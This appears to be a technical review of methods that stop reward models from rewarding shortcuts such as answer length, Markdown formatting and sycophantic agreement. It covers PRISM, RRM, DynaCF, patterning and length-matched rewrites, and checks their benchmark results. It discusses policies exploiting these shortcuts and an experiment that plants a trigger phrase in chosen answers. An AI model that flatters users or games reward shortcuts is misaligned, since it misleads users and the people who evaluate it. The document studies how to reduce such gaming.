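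The batch term resembles the correlation penalty in *ODIN*, but PRISM has no separate length head to absorb annotators' preference for long answers. PRISM also squares the correlation, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the correlation shrinks as the correlation does, and is a quarter as large at 0.1 as at 0.4. ODIN uses the absolute value, which gives a gradient of the same size at both.

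### The features and the schedule

Two of the features are computed by fixed rules. One is length, which Ye and colleagues describe as a count of characters in one passage of their paper and of tokens in another. The other is the type-token ratio, the number of different tokens divided by the total number. If each word counts as a token, the ratio for "the cat sat on the mat" is 5/6. Longer texts repeat common words more often, which lowers the ratio, so the two features overlap.

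GPT-4o scores the other four (sycophancy, tone, creativity and helpfulness) from 0 to 10. On the sycophancy scale, 0 means "completely independent and willing to disagree with the user" and 10 means excessive agreement and flattery. The tone prompt has GPT-4o rate how formal the text is, although the theory's example of a change in tone was from positive to negative. For helpfulness, it rates how helpful and informative the answer is.

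When a call to GPT-4o fails, PRISM uses a cruder rule. The sycophancy score starts at 5, gains half a point for each word or phrase such as "absolutely" or "I agree", and loses half a point for each one such as "however" or "actually". One answer in the paper begins "Absolutely. Transparency is absolutely essential", which would raise the score from 5 to 6. A reply that starts "Absolutely not" would also gain half a point, even though it disagrees with the user.

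The training data contain about 796,000 pairs, so scoring every answer on all four scales would take up to 6.4 million GPT-4o scores, or fewer if some answers repeat. Ye and colleagues store the scores for reuse, but they list the amount of scoring among the method's limitations.

Ye et al. did not tune $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Both rise linearly from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first half of training and then fall to 0.06 by the end. The network learns the weights $\alpha_j$ along with its other parameters, through a softmax layer that keeps them positive and makes them sum to one.

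### Two pairs through the kernel term

An example with two preference pairs shows what the kernel term does. The reward model initially scores the two answers in each pair equally, so both margins are zero. In one pair the answers match on every shortcut feature, and in the other they are far apart on all of them. $\lambda_1$ is set to its maximum of 0.1. Training pushes each margin upwards with a strength equal to the size of the loss's slope, $\sigma(\lambda_1\mathcal K_{\text{inv}}-\Delta)$.

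| | Answers match on all features | Answers far apart on all features |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel $\mathcal K_{\text{inv}}$ | 1 | about 0 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Loss with the kernel term | 0.744 | 0.693 |
| Upward push on the margin | 0.525 | 0.500 |

The matched pair gets 5 percent more weight. This extra weight grows with the margin but cannot exceed $e^{0.1}-1$, about 10.5 percent. By the end of training, when $\lambda_1$ is 0.06, the limit is about 6 percent. So the effect of the kernel term is to reweight the data mildly.

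The direction of this reweighting is sensible, because when two answers have the same length and sycophancy score, neither feature can explain the annotator's choice, and the network has to rely on other features. If annotators choose one of two matched answers 70 percent of the time, the reweighting raises the best reward gap from 0.85 to 0.89.

The kernel weighting does little to correct a preference for length that the model has already learned. The answers in a matched pair are the same length, so the extra weight can't change how much the model rewards length. When the answers differ greatly in length, the kernel is near zero and the loss is the ordinary one. The kernel also depends only on the size of the difference, not its direction. A pair in which annotators chose the shorter answer is good evidence against a length shortcut, but it gets the same weight as a pair in which they chose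 the longer one.

Subtracting a number inside the logistic function is an established technique. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on RLHF, writes the general margin loss as

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m(y_w,y_l)\big),$$

in which $m(y_w,y_l)$ is larger when annotators rated the chosen answer as much better. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on a family of open models from Meta, compares two sets of values for clear preferences, one from 1/3 to 1 and the other from 1 to 3. Tripling the values raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 80.4 to 80.7 percent, lowered it on near ties from 55.0 to 54.3 percent, and left the average almost unchanged, at 63.0 and 62.9 percent. Meta removed the term for the next generation because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefit had shrunk as the data grew.

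The most PRISM subtracts is 0.1, less than a third of the smallest non-zero value Llama 2 subtracts. Their reward scales may differ, and PRISM's subtraction depends on shortcut features rather than annotators' ratings. Still, such a small term seems unlikely to change the reward model much.

The weights $\alpha_j$ could shrink the kernel term further. A larger kernel always raises the loss, so training can reduce the loss by moving weight to features on which the answers already differ. Suppose the similarity in length averages 0.1 over the training pairs and the similarity in sycophancy averages 0.9. With equal weights the average kernel is 0.5, and moving all the weight to length lowers it to 0.1. This reduces the loss without making the reward model any less sycophantic.

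This may not happen in a real run. If the softmax layer shares the network's learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, and the optimiser takes steps of about that size, even 100,000 steps would change each of the layer's inputs by only about 0.2. The weights would then stay close to their starting values, so learning them would serve little purpose. Fixing them in advance would avoid the problem.

### What the decorrelation term does

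The batch term probably accounts for most of PRISM's effect, because it directly penalises the reward for varying with a feature. This is an inference from the formulas, since Ye and colleagues report no run with only one of the two terms.

The earlier example shows the penalty's effect. It has 1,000 preference pairs, and in 200 of them accuracy and length favour different answers. As before, $a$ is the weight on accuracy and $b$ the weight on length. Adding the decorrelation penalty for length, computed over all 2,000 answers, and minimising the loss again gives the following weights.

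| Accurate / longer answer chosen in the 200 pairs | No penalty | $\lambda_2=0.06$ | $\lambda_2=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 / 20 | $a=2.20$, $b=0$ | $a=2.42$, $b=-0.38$ | $a=2.55$, $b=-0.59$ |
| 60 / 140 | $a=0.67$, $b=1.52$ | $a=0.78$, $b=1.45$ | $a=0.86$, $b=1.39$ |

In the first row, annotators cared only about accuracy, and the ordinary loss recovers a reward for accuracy alone. That reward still has a correlation of 0.6 with length, because accurate answers are usually longer in these data. The penalty still applies to this correlation and makes the model mark down long answers. In the second row, annotators did favour length, but the penalty removes less than a tenth of the weight on it.

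The conflict between invariance and zero correlation carries over to neural networks, although the numbers in this example don't, because it has only two features and a linear reward. An invariant reward gives an answer and its padded copy the same score. A reward with no correlation to length has to offset the score for any quality that tends to come with length, which in this example requires $b=-0.6a$. The two conditions coincide only when the wanted qualities are uncorrelated with length in the batch.

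A neural network also has a way to satisfy the penalty without changing any preference. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores any amount added to all answers to the same prompt, but the correlation is taken over answers to different prompts and does depend on such amounts. Take one prompt with answers of 100 and 200 tokens, and another with answers of 500 and 600 tokens. Suppose the longer answer scores one point more for each prompt:

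| | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 500 tokens | 600 tokens | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Second prompt lowered by 0.25 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The correlation has disappeared, but the longer answer still scores one point higher on both prompts. ODIN's pooled correlation had the same weakness. Computing the correlation from differences between the two answers to each prompt would fix this, because subtracting cancels each prompt's offset.

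Small batches make the correlation estimates noisy. Even when the reward is independent of a normally distributed feature, the squared correlation over $b$ independent answers averages $1/(b-1)$, or about 0.07 for 16 answers. With six features, the penalty would average about 0.4 even if the reward were unrelated to all of them. *ODIN* reduces this noise by collecting rewards and lengths from all processors before computing the correlation, but also notes that training on small batches makes perfect decorrelation hard to reach.

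### Where the theory and the method part ways

The kernel in the loss measures only shortcuts, which the kernel in the theory ignores. For example, an answer and a copy of it with three paragraphs of padding lie in the same orbit, so the kernel in the theory treats them as the same object. The length part of the kernel in the loss is near zero for this pair because their lengths are so different. The kernel in the loss also gives a value of 1 to a correct and an incorrect answer that match in length, tone and the other shortcut features, even though correctness is what matters.

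Ye and colleagues describe the kernel term as subtracting the effect of the spurious features from the margin. But a kernel measures similarity, so the term subtracts most when the answers don't differ in those features, and then the features have no effect on the margin. Subtracting $\lambda_1(1-\mathcal K_{\text{inv}})$ instead would match their description better but would probably work worse, because it would give extra weight to pairs that differ in length, where the model can widen the margin by rewarding length. PRISM's reweighting is therefore easier to defend as a way to weight pairs than as a consequence of the invariant kernel.

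Changing the length of a text isn't obviously a group action either. Every transformation in a group must have an exact inverse, but many different texts can shorten to the same summary, so the original can't be recovered from the summary alone. Mroueh and colleagues also assume that the group is compact, which makes it possible to average evenly over its transformations but rules out adding padding without limit. Their group must be unitary as well, so applying the same transformation to two answers must preserve the distance between them. But if a language model represents each answer as a vector, appending the same long paragraph to both will probably bring the vectors closer together.

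The idea also works under weaker requirements than these. Haasdonk and colleagues averaged over only part of a group, and Haasdonk and Burkhardt, in *Invariant Kernel Functions for Pattern Analysis and Machine Learning*, extended the approach to transformations that don't form a group. One could average a kernel over a handful of rewrites of each answer and get approximate invariance to that kind of rewriting. The rewrites would have to stay modest, just as Haasdonk and colleagues kept their rotations small, because an explanation that loses enough sentences no longer explains anything.

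The labels create a more basic mismatch. Mroueh and colleagues assume that transforming an object leaves the probability of each label unchanged, as when someone shifts a handwritten 7 by two pixels. Their classifier can then learn from one version of each object and apply what it learns to the other versions. In preference data, the probability that annotators choose an answer may well depend on its length or on how much it flatters. If the labels were already invariant to these features, there would be no label bias to correct. The assumption could hold for the true reward, but we can't tell from the preference pairs whether it does.

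### What the generalisation bound covers

Ye and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the reward model's expected loss exceeds the lowest loss achievable within a certain class of reward functions by at most the sum of three terms. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of preference pairs. The second is proportional to $\lambda_1$ and shrinks with more templates, more sampled transformations and more thresholds. The third is proportional to $\lambda_2$, grows with the square root of the number of shortcut features and shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

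The bound assumes that a change in the margin changes the loss by at most a fixed multiple of that change, which is true of the Bradley-Terry loss. It also assumes that the reward function has limited size within the function space generated by $\mathcal K_{\text{inv}}$, which consists of weighted sums of kernel values and their limits. This second assumption is a problem because the trained kernel depends on an answer only through its shortcut features, so every function in that space does too. With that kernel, the bound applies only to rewards built entirely from length, type-token ratio, sycophancy and the other listed features, while the actual reward model is a large neural network that reads the whole text.

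The statement is also imprecise in other ways. The symbol $m$ stands for the number of templates in the second term and the number of shortcut features in the third. If it means the six features in both, the template part of the second term is proportional to $2/\sqrt6$, about 0.82, which is not a small error. The proof also defines the reward function on the left side of the inequality as the one with the lowest expected loss in the class. Its loss can't exceed the lowest loss in the class, so the inequality holds trivially. The theorem by Mroueh and colleagues is informative because it concerns the function that does best on the training data, and Ye et al. probably meant the same function.

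Even a corrected bound would cover only new pairs from the same source as the training data, where shortcuts still work. This kind of bound can't show that PRISM removes shortcuts, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

### What goes on the list

The features that Ye and colleagues extract for the penalties include helpfulness and creativity. But a chat assistant's reward is largely meant to measure helpfulness. About 115,000 of their training pairs come from a collection in which annotators compared answers for helpfulness. On those pairs, the Bradley-Terry part of the loss trains the model to give the more helpful answer a higher reward, while the decorrelation part penalises it when its rewards agree with GPT-4o's helpfulness scores.

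Some suppression could be useful if GPT-4o's score mostly reflects length and polish. The penalty is also weak enough that the model can keep most of a preference that annotators really have, as the second row of the table of weights suggests for length. But the loss does not distinguish a score that reflects length and polish from one that reflects a real preference. It treats helpfulness and flattery scores the same way, and would do the same with an accuracy score.

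The sycophancy score has a milder version of this problem. It measures agreement, and GPT-4o has no instruction to check whether the user is right. An answer that confirms a user's true belief can therefore score as more sycophantic than one that disputes it, and the penalty then also discourages agreeing with a user who is right.

A fixed list also doesn't reflect what the reward model has learned. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that measures this during training. The method changes surface properties of the chosen answer, such as formatting and verbosity, checks how far the margin moves, and gives less weight to pairs whose margin moves a lot. Recomputing the weights throughout training raised a 4-billion-parameter reward model's overall RM-Bench accuracy from 69.0 percent under the plain Bradley-Terry loss to 73.1 percent. Computing them once before training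 lowered it to 66.4 percent.

The result is a reason for caution about fixed weights in general, but it doesn't apply directly to PRISM. The fixed weights in that experiment came from a model that had not yet learned any preferences, so they may have been close to noise, whereas PRISM calculates its kernel from the texts. Those weights could also reduce a pair's influence by up to 90 percent, far more than PRISM's kernel term can. PRISM's batch term changes with the current model, because its size depends on the current correlation.

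Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation "benefits from prior knowledge about specific shortcuts", such as length, tone and sycophancy, and they leave automatic detection to future work. They also list as an advantage that PRISM needs no additional labels for such attributes. It does avoid human labels, but it uses GPT-4o's scores instead, and someone still has to choose which attributes GPT-4o scores. If the list omits jargon, the reward model can keep rewarding it. The penalty also works against any quality on the list that people want. A developer would therefore need to test each attribute before adding it, for instance by comparing the reward model's choices with people's on rewritten pairs.

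## PRISM: what the experiments show

Ye and colleagues tested PRISM by measuring the reward model's accuracy on two benchmarks, the correlation of its rewards with three shortcut features, and the quality of policies optimised against it. PRISM is more accurate than a plain Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, but it is much less clear that this is because it relies less on shortcuts. The RM-Bench results suggest that its rewards still strongly favour elaborate style.

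### Training data and baselines

The training pairs come from eight public datasets in a collection by the RLHFlow project. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe the collection in *RLHF Workflow* and give the average answer length in each dataset.

| Dataset | Pairs | Labels from | Chosen answer (tokens) | Rejected answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | GPT-4 | 280 | 211 |
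| UltraInteract | 161,927 | GPT-4 | 397 | 417 |
| HH-RLHF | 115,396 | people | 82 | 74 |
| SHP | 93,301 | people | 174 | 89 |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | people | 116 | 89 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | people | 70 | 75 |
| Capybara | 14,811 | GPT-4 | 348 | 402 |
| Orca | 6,926 | GPT-4 | 165 | 261 |
| All eight | 796,391 | | 248 | 212 |

In this collection, chosen answers are on average 36 tokens longer than rejected ones, so a reward model could use length as a shortcut. GPT-4 supplied about two thirds of the labels, so any label bias comes largely from GPT-4 rather than from people.

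Other groups trained most of the baseline reward models on different datasets, often starting from a different base model. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets may favour domains such as mathematics or code. A difference between PRISM and one of these baselines could therefore come from the data or the base model as easily as from the loss.

### RewardBench: about three points over a plain model

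The table gives accuracy in percent on the four sections of RewardBench, with averages recalculated from the section scores. GRM regularises the network's hidden states, and SSRM continues training on pairs that the reward model itself has labelled. Neither penalises a list of shortcut features.

| Reward model | Average | Reasoning | Safety | Chat Hard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry, Llama-3 8B | 84.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 65.1 | 99.4 |
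| SSRM, Llama-3 8B | 86.2 | 92.0 | 88.8 | 65.3 | 98.6 |
| GRM, Llama-3 8B | 87.0 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 98.6 |
| Pairwise preference model, Llama-3 8B | 87.1 | 94.7 | 89.7 | 65.8 | 98.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3 8B | 87.8 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 68.3 | 98.7 |
| HelpSteer2 reward model, Llama-3 70B | 88.8 | 90.7 | 92.8 | 80.3 | 91.3 |

The PRISM paper lists the plain model's four section scores twice, once with an overall score of 83.6 and once with 84.7. The four scores average 84.7, so PRISM's gain is 3.1 points, not 4.2.

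Four other rows in the paper also have an overall score below the average of their sections. The likely cause is a fifth section, made up of older test sets, which RewardBench originally included at half weight. Scores between about 66 and 75 on that section would explain all five rows. The correction puts the HelpSteer2 reward model first, because its four sections average 88.8, although the paper gives it 86.3 overall. That model is almost nine times the size of PRISM, which still leads among the 8-billion-parameter models.

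The comparison between PRISM and the plain model is reasonably close to controlled. The plain model's section scores match those that Dong and colleagues report for their Bradley-Terry model, which they trained with the same learning rate as PRISM and on the same eight datasets, plus two small ones for code and mathematics. But different groups trained the two models, and other settings may have differed.

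More than half of the gain comes from the Reasoning section, where PRISM is 6.7 points ahead. A gain of this size doesn't require a shortcut penalty. Dong and colleagues trained a pairwise preference model on their data, from the same base, to read both answers together and predict which one the annotator chose. It scored 94.7 on Reasoning and 87.1 overall. PRISM beat it by 2.5 points on Chat Hard and 1.4 on Safety, so those sections are better evidence of something specific to PRISM.

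### RM-Bench: a below-chance score on Hard pairs

On RM-Bench, PRISM scored 90.6 percent on Easy pairs, 76.3 on Normal and 46.9 on Hard. The Hard score matters most for a method meant to remove shortcuts, because Hard pairs are the only ones where a preference for elaborate answers favours the wrong answer. Ye and colleagues emphasise the average of 71.0, the highest in their comparison.

PRISM's score of 46.9 on Hard pairs is below chance, meaning that when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, PRISM rated it higher slightly more often than not. Failure to detect errors can't explain this by itself, since a model whose ratings were unaffected by errors or style would score about 50. Five of the twelve baselines did better on Hard pairs, with URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B highest at 53.0. PRISM's score on Easy pairs was the second highest of the thirteen models.

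The earlier method for separating accuracy from length also works here as a rough summary. Let $a$ be the pull of correctness and $b$ the pull of style, so that they add up on Easy pairs and oppose each other on Hard ones. With $E$ and $H$ for the Easy and Hard accuracies and $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$,

$$a=\tfrac12\big(\operatorname{logit}E+\operatorname{logit}H\big),\qquad b=\tfrac12\big(\operatorname{logit}E-\operatorname{logit}H\big).$$

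A Hard score below 50 percent means that $b$ exceeds $a$.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness, $a$ | Style, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 1.07 | 1.19 |

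FsfairX is the most informative baseline because it is probably a release of Dong and colleagues' plain model. The PRISM paper doesn't include it, but Liu and colleagues do in their original RM-Bench results, and the baseline figures in the two papers otherwise match. PRISM scores 4.1 points higher than FsfairX on Easy pairs, 5.0 on Normal and 3.6 on Hard. This looks like a general improvement in accuracy. Removing a preference for style should have narrowed the gap between the Easy and Hard scores, but the gap is 43.7 points for PRISM and 43.2 for FsfairX.

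The effect of style is 1.34 times that of correctness for FsfairX and 1.12 times for PRISM. The ratio is lower for PRISM because it responds more strongly to correctness, not because it responds less strongly to style. The two models also have slightly different bases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so some of the improvement may not be due to PRISM.

### An inconsistent row

PRISM's RM-Bench scores are inconsistent. Its domain scores are 70.6 for Chat, 70.8 for Math, 57.0 for Code and 94.1 for Safety, which average 73.1. Its three difficulty scores average 71.3, though the paper reports an average of 71.0. The domain and difficulty averages summarise the same comparisons, so they should agree, as they do to within about 0.1 points for all twelve baselines. Weighting the domains by their number of prompts widens the gap by raising the domain average to 76.2.

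At least one of the printed scores must therefore be wrong, or they come from different runs. If the domain scores are right and only the Hard score is wrong, the true Hard score would be 52.5, above chance but still below URM's 53.0, and the pull of style would be 1.08, no weaker than for FsfairX. The doubts about style therefore remain either way, but PRISM's lead over Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B in average score is 0.9 points as printed and 3.0 points according to the domain scores.

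### Near-zero correlations

Ye and colleagues also correlated rewards with length, tone and sycophancy across the answers in RM-Bench. Rewards from a plain Bradley-Terry model based on Llama-3.1-8B correlated strongly with length and less strongly with tone and sycophancy. For PRISM, all three correlations were close to zero.

This is compatible with the Hard score, which suggests that the model favours long wrong answers. ODIN showed that a reward model can prefer the longer answer to each prompt even when reward and length are uncorrelated across all prompts. In RM-Bench, answers to chat and safety prompts average about 225 tokens, and answers to mathematics and code prompts about 540. Imagine a reward model that ignores correctness and adds one point for each step up in style, from concise to detailed to Markdown. If it also added about 1.5 points to every chat and safety answer, its overall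 correlation with length would be zero, but it would score 100 percent on Easy pairs and 0 on Hard ones.

PRISM's training could well produce such offsets, since its decorrelation penalty favours them. Researchers could check this without new training by subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length before computing the correlation.

Formatting is another possible explanation. In one third of the Hard comparisons, the right answer is detailed plain text and the wrong one is detailed text with Markdown. The two differ mainly in formatting, although the Markdown version is often longer too. PRISM has no penalty for formatting, so the model could have become less sensitive to length and still gotten many of these comparisons wrong.

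The result for sycophancy is hard to interpret because RM-Bench isn't designed to test it. Its prompts are requests for facts, code, math solutions, or help that may or may not be harmful, and few are likely to involve a user defending a mistaken belief. Zero may also be the wrong target, because the correct response to a harmful request is a refusal, and a judge of sycophancy may well rate compliance as more agreeable. A better test would be whether PRISM scores corrections of a user's false belief above endorsements of it, as in the experiments of Sharma and colleagues and of Shapira and colleagues.

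The published correlations also leave out type-token ratio, creativity and helpfulness, all of which PRISM penalises. Helpfulness is the most important omission, because if PRISM's rewards no longer correlated with it even among answers to the same prompt, the penalty would probably have removed something people want.

### Policies trained or selected with PRISM

In the policy tests, Ye and colleagues compared PRISM with a plain reward model, with ODIN and with RRM, a method that changes the training pairs. The policies started from Gemma models with 9 billion parameters and used data from UltraFeedback. One set of policies used best-of-8 selection. For the other, they generated answers with Gemma-2-9b-it, labelled them with each reward model, and used DPO to train a policy on the labels.

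Ye and colleagues then used AlpacaEval 2 to measure each policy's raw win rate, length-controlled win rate and average answer length. They conclude that PRISM led to higher win rates with answers of moderate length. These policy results are useful because the earlier experiments on length showed that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy.

But this is a fairly weak test. Best-of-8 keeps a policy close to its reference model, and UltraFeedback supplied 43 percent of PRISM's training pairs, so the reward model was probably trained on prompts the same as or similar to those used for DPO. Stronger optimisation on new prompts would be more likely to expose the reward model's remaining weaknesses.

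The judge is also limited, because length-controlled win rates adjust for length but not for flattery or formatting. A policy that had switched from long answers to heavily formatted ones could still do well. Ye and colleagues say that PRISM makes policies depend less on shortcuts, but length is the only shortcut they measure in the policies. They report no test of whether the policies agree with mistaken users or exploit features that PRISM doesn't penalise.

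### How much the scores could vary

Ye and colleagues report no error bars because, they say, their method is deterministic. The loss formula is deterministic, but training a reward model normally involves random choices, such as the order of the data and the initial weights of the new output layer.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a plain Gemma 2 9B reward model five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation across runs was 1.2 points on RM-Bench's Hard pairs and 0.7 on its overall score. If PRISM and Skywork-Reward vary by similar amounts, the difference in overall score between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 1.0 point, so PRISM's reported lead of 0.9 could easily be chance. Its lead on the Hard pairs is only 0.3 points.

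The choice of test prompts also adds uncertainty. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, but only 129 are for chat, which counts for a quarter of the score. The resulting standard error of the Hard score is at most about 1.6 points. Two models tested on the same prompts share some of this error, so it matters less when comparing them. The 3.1-point gain over the plain model on RewardBench is less likely to be noise, particularly the 6.7-point gain on Reasoning.

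The RM-Bench comparison also needs a plain model trained on the same pairs from the same base. Ye and colleagues used a plain Llama-3.1-8B model for the correlations but don't report its RM-Bench accuracy, which might have shown directly whether PRISM narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard pairs.

### Later work on the same benchmark

There appears to be no published replication of PRISM. Two later methods share its name, but neither is a test of it. One is the reward model of Zhou and colleagues, and the other, in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), concerns models that score individual reasoning steps.

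Other researchers have since tested different corrections on RM-Bench against plain models trained on the same data. These include DynaCF, a reweighting method by Liu and colleagues, and patterning, a method by Wang and colleagues. Patterning estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's loss on parts of RM-Bench, then reweights the pairs to approach a chosen target and retrains the model. One version uses three targets, one for each difficulty level, and the other uses fifteen, which also separate the domains.

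| Correction | Easy | Hard | Correctness, $a$ | Style, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | 91.3 → 91.1 | 41.3 → 50.0 | 1.00 → 1.16 | 1.35 → 1.16 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 49.8 → 54.4 | 1.11 → 1.21 | 1.12 → 1.03 |
| Patterning, three targets | 87.6 → 73.6 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 0.82 → 0.65 | 1.13 → 0.38 |
| Patterning, fifteen targets | 87.6 → 82.0 | 42.4 → 52.6 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 1.13 → 0.71 |
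| PRISM, compared with FsfairX | 86.5 → 90.6 | 43.3 → 46.9 | 0.79 → 1.07 | 1.06 → 1.19 |

PRISM is the only method in the table that did not reduce the influence of style. Making a model less sensitive to style often lowers its Easy score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports this trade-off for existing corrections. With three targets, patterning gained 14.2 points on Hard pairs and lost 14.0 on Easy ones. DynaCF avoided the loss, apparently because its models also became better at recognising correct answers.

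Patterning outperforms PRISM on RM-Bench partly because Wang and colleagues used that benchmark to choose the weights. On RewardBench 2, which they kept for validation, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and by 4.3 with fifteen. PRISM's loss was set without RM-Bench, so its smaller gains on RM-Bench are a fairer measure of how well it generalises.

The choice of base model and data can matter more than the correction. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model on the HelpSteer3 dataset without correcting for shortcuts. It scored 72.2 overall on RM-Bench and 49.8 on Hard pairs, both higher than PRISM's printed scores.

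PRISM therefore probably improves accuracy, and there is some evidence that it produces better policies. It is still unclear whether it reduces reliance on shortcuts. A convincing test would train four reward models on the same 796,391 pairs: a plain one, one with only the kernel term, one with only the decorrelation penalty, and one with both. Training each with several seeds, then comparing Easy and Hard scores and correlations within each prompt, would show which part of PRISM helps and whether it makes the model less sensitive to length. Testing for reliance on formatting, without penalizing it in training, would show whether the model had merely switched to another shortcut.

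## Changing the training pairs to break the correlation

PRISM adds penalties to the loss. Other methods keep the usual loss and change the training pairs so that a shortcut no longer predicts which answer wins. One way is to discard pairs until winning and losing answers are balanced in length, but this reduces accuracy. More recent methods add pairs or change how much each pair counts.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

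*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two answers determine a contextual signal $S$, which is how much better one answer serves the prompt than the other. The two answers alone determine an artifact $A$, such as a difference in length or formatting. The annotator's choice $C$ depends on $S$ and perhaps on $A$. A robust reward model (RRM) should behave as if no arrow ran from $A$ to $C$.

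Ordinary preference pairs often can't separate the two influences, so the method adds answers written for other prompts. It shuffles the dataset twice, which gives each prompt four borrowed answers besides its own two. In the new pairs, it labels an answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as tied.

Suppose annotators chose an answer with bold text over a plain one for both "How long should I boil an egg?" and "Who painted Guernica?" The answers to the second prompt can then be paired with the first prompt.

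| Pair shown with the egg prompt | Label | The rule "pick the bold answer" is |
|---|---|---|
| Bold egg answer, plain egg answer | Bold egg answer wins | right |
| Bold egg answer, plain Guernica answer | Egg answer wins | right |
| Plain egg answer, bold Guernica answer | Egg answer wins | wrong |
| Egg and Guernica answers in the same format | Egg answer wins | no help |
| Bold Guernica answer, plain Guernica answer | Tie | half right |

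In the third row, only relevance to the prompt can explain the label. With answers borrowed from two other prompts, each original pair yields 14 new ones. Eight compare one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed answer, and six compare two borrowed answers. If the bold answer won for all three prompts, the rule of choosing the bold answer is right for every original pair. In the enlarged set, it is right for only five out of nine pairs whose answers differ in formatting, counting each pair labelled a tie as half right.

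Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach the model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore scored a random half of them with a plain reward model and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. This expanded the training set from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. By these figures, the plain model was off by that much on roughly a third of the new pairs it scored, either because it rated a borrowed answer too highly or because it rated one irrelevant answer above another.

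Both reward models started from Gemma-2-9b-it and took the two answers together as input. The table shows how policies selected or trained with them performed on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Plain | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | RRM | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Plain | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
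| Best-of-64 | RRM | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Plain | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

The DPO policy's length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points, but its raw win rate rose by only 2. The improvement is still real, because the judge favours long answers and the RRM policy won slightly more often with answers 29 percent shorter. RRM's advantage also grew from best-of-8 to best-of-64, where a remaining shortcut should do more damage.

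Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test by planting a shortcut. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers and retrained both reward models. They then added the same words to the start of a random subset of a policy's answers. Best-of-N selection picked the marked answers less often when it used the RRM than when it used the plain model.

On RewardBench, the RRM's average accuracy rose from 80.61 to 84.15 percent, mainly because its Chat Hard score rose from 51.54 to 65.57. Its Reasoning score fell from 94.58 to 90.62. Liu and colleagues suggest that such artifacts affect mathematics and code less, and that developers can check answers there against known solutions instead. This could explain why Reasoning didn't improve, but not why it got worse. The labelling rules are a likelier cause of the drop. In half of the pairs with one borrowed answer,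 the winner is an answer that annotators had rejected, which for a mathematics problem may be a wrong solution. Liu and colleagues assume that rejected answers are still acceptable, which is least plausible when an answer is either right or wrong.

The paper also includes a proof that training on the enlarged dataset removes the arrow from $A$ to $C$, but the labels don't guarantee this. Suppose a reward model gives 0 points to any answer that ignores the prompt, 10 to any answer that addresses it, and 1 extra point to a relevant answer with bold text. This model fits every label in the egg example and still prefers bold text whenever both answers are relevant. The added pairs make a shortcut less useful during training but don't rule it out. The ties between borrowed answers contributed little, since the DPO policy still had a length-controlled win rate of 51.73 percent without them.

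The method also doesn't address sycophancy. Agreement with the user depends partly on the prompt, so it belongs to $S$ in the causal graph, the part that the reward model is supposed to keep.

### Length and content, one at a time

Kim and colleagues made their own pairs by rewriting answers. They took 50,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was longer, ignored the annotators' labels and scored the answers with a reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B. When this model preferred a long answer $A$ to a shorter answer $B$, GPT-4o-mini wrote $A'$, which had the content of $A$ at the length of $B$. If the model then preferred $B$ to $A'$, they concluded that $A$ had won because of its length. They used several rewrites per pair and found that 47 percent of the pairs were biased by this test.

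For each biased pair, the new training data contain pairs with $B$ chosen over $A'$ and pairs with $A$ chosen over $A''$, a version of $A$ with worse content, for example with details removed. The two answers in every new pair are about equally long, so length can't explain any of the 412,286 labels.

The preference may also change because shortening $A$ removed something useful, in which case $B$ deserves to beat $A'$ but not $A$. A classifier checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning, but an explanation can keep its general meaning and lose the step a beginner needed. The label that puts $B$ above $A'$ also only repeats the reward model's preference at equal length, so it is no more accurate than that model.

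Against answers from Llama-2-7B-chat, the policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 18.97 percent with the plain reward model to 37.18 percent with the corrected one. Its raw win rate rose from 28.45 to 32.55 percent, although its answers were 45 percent shorter.

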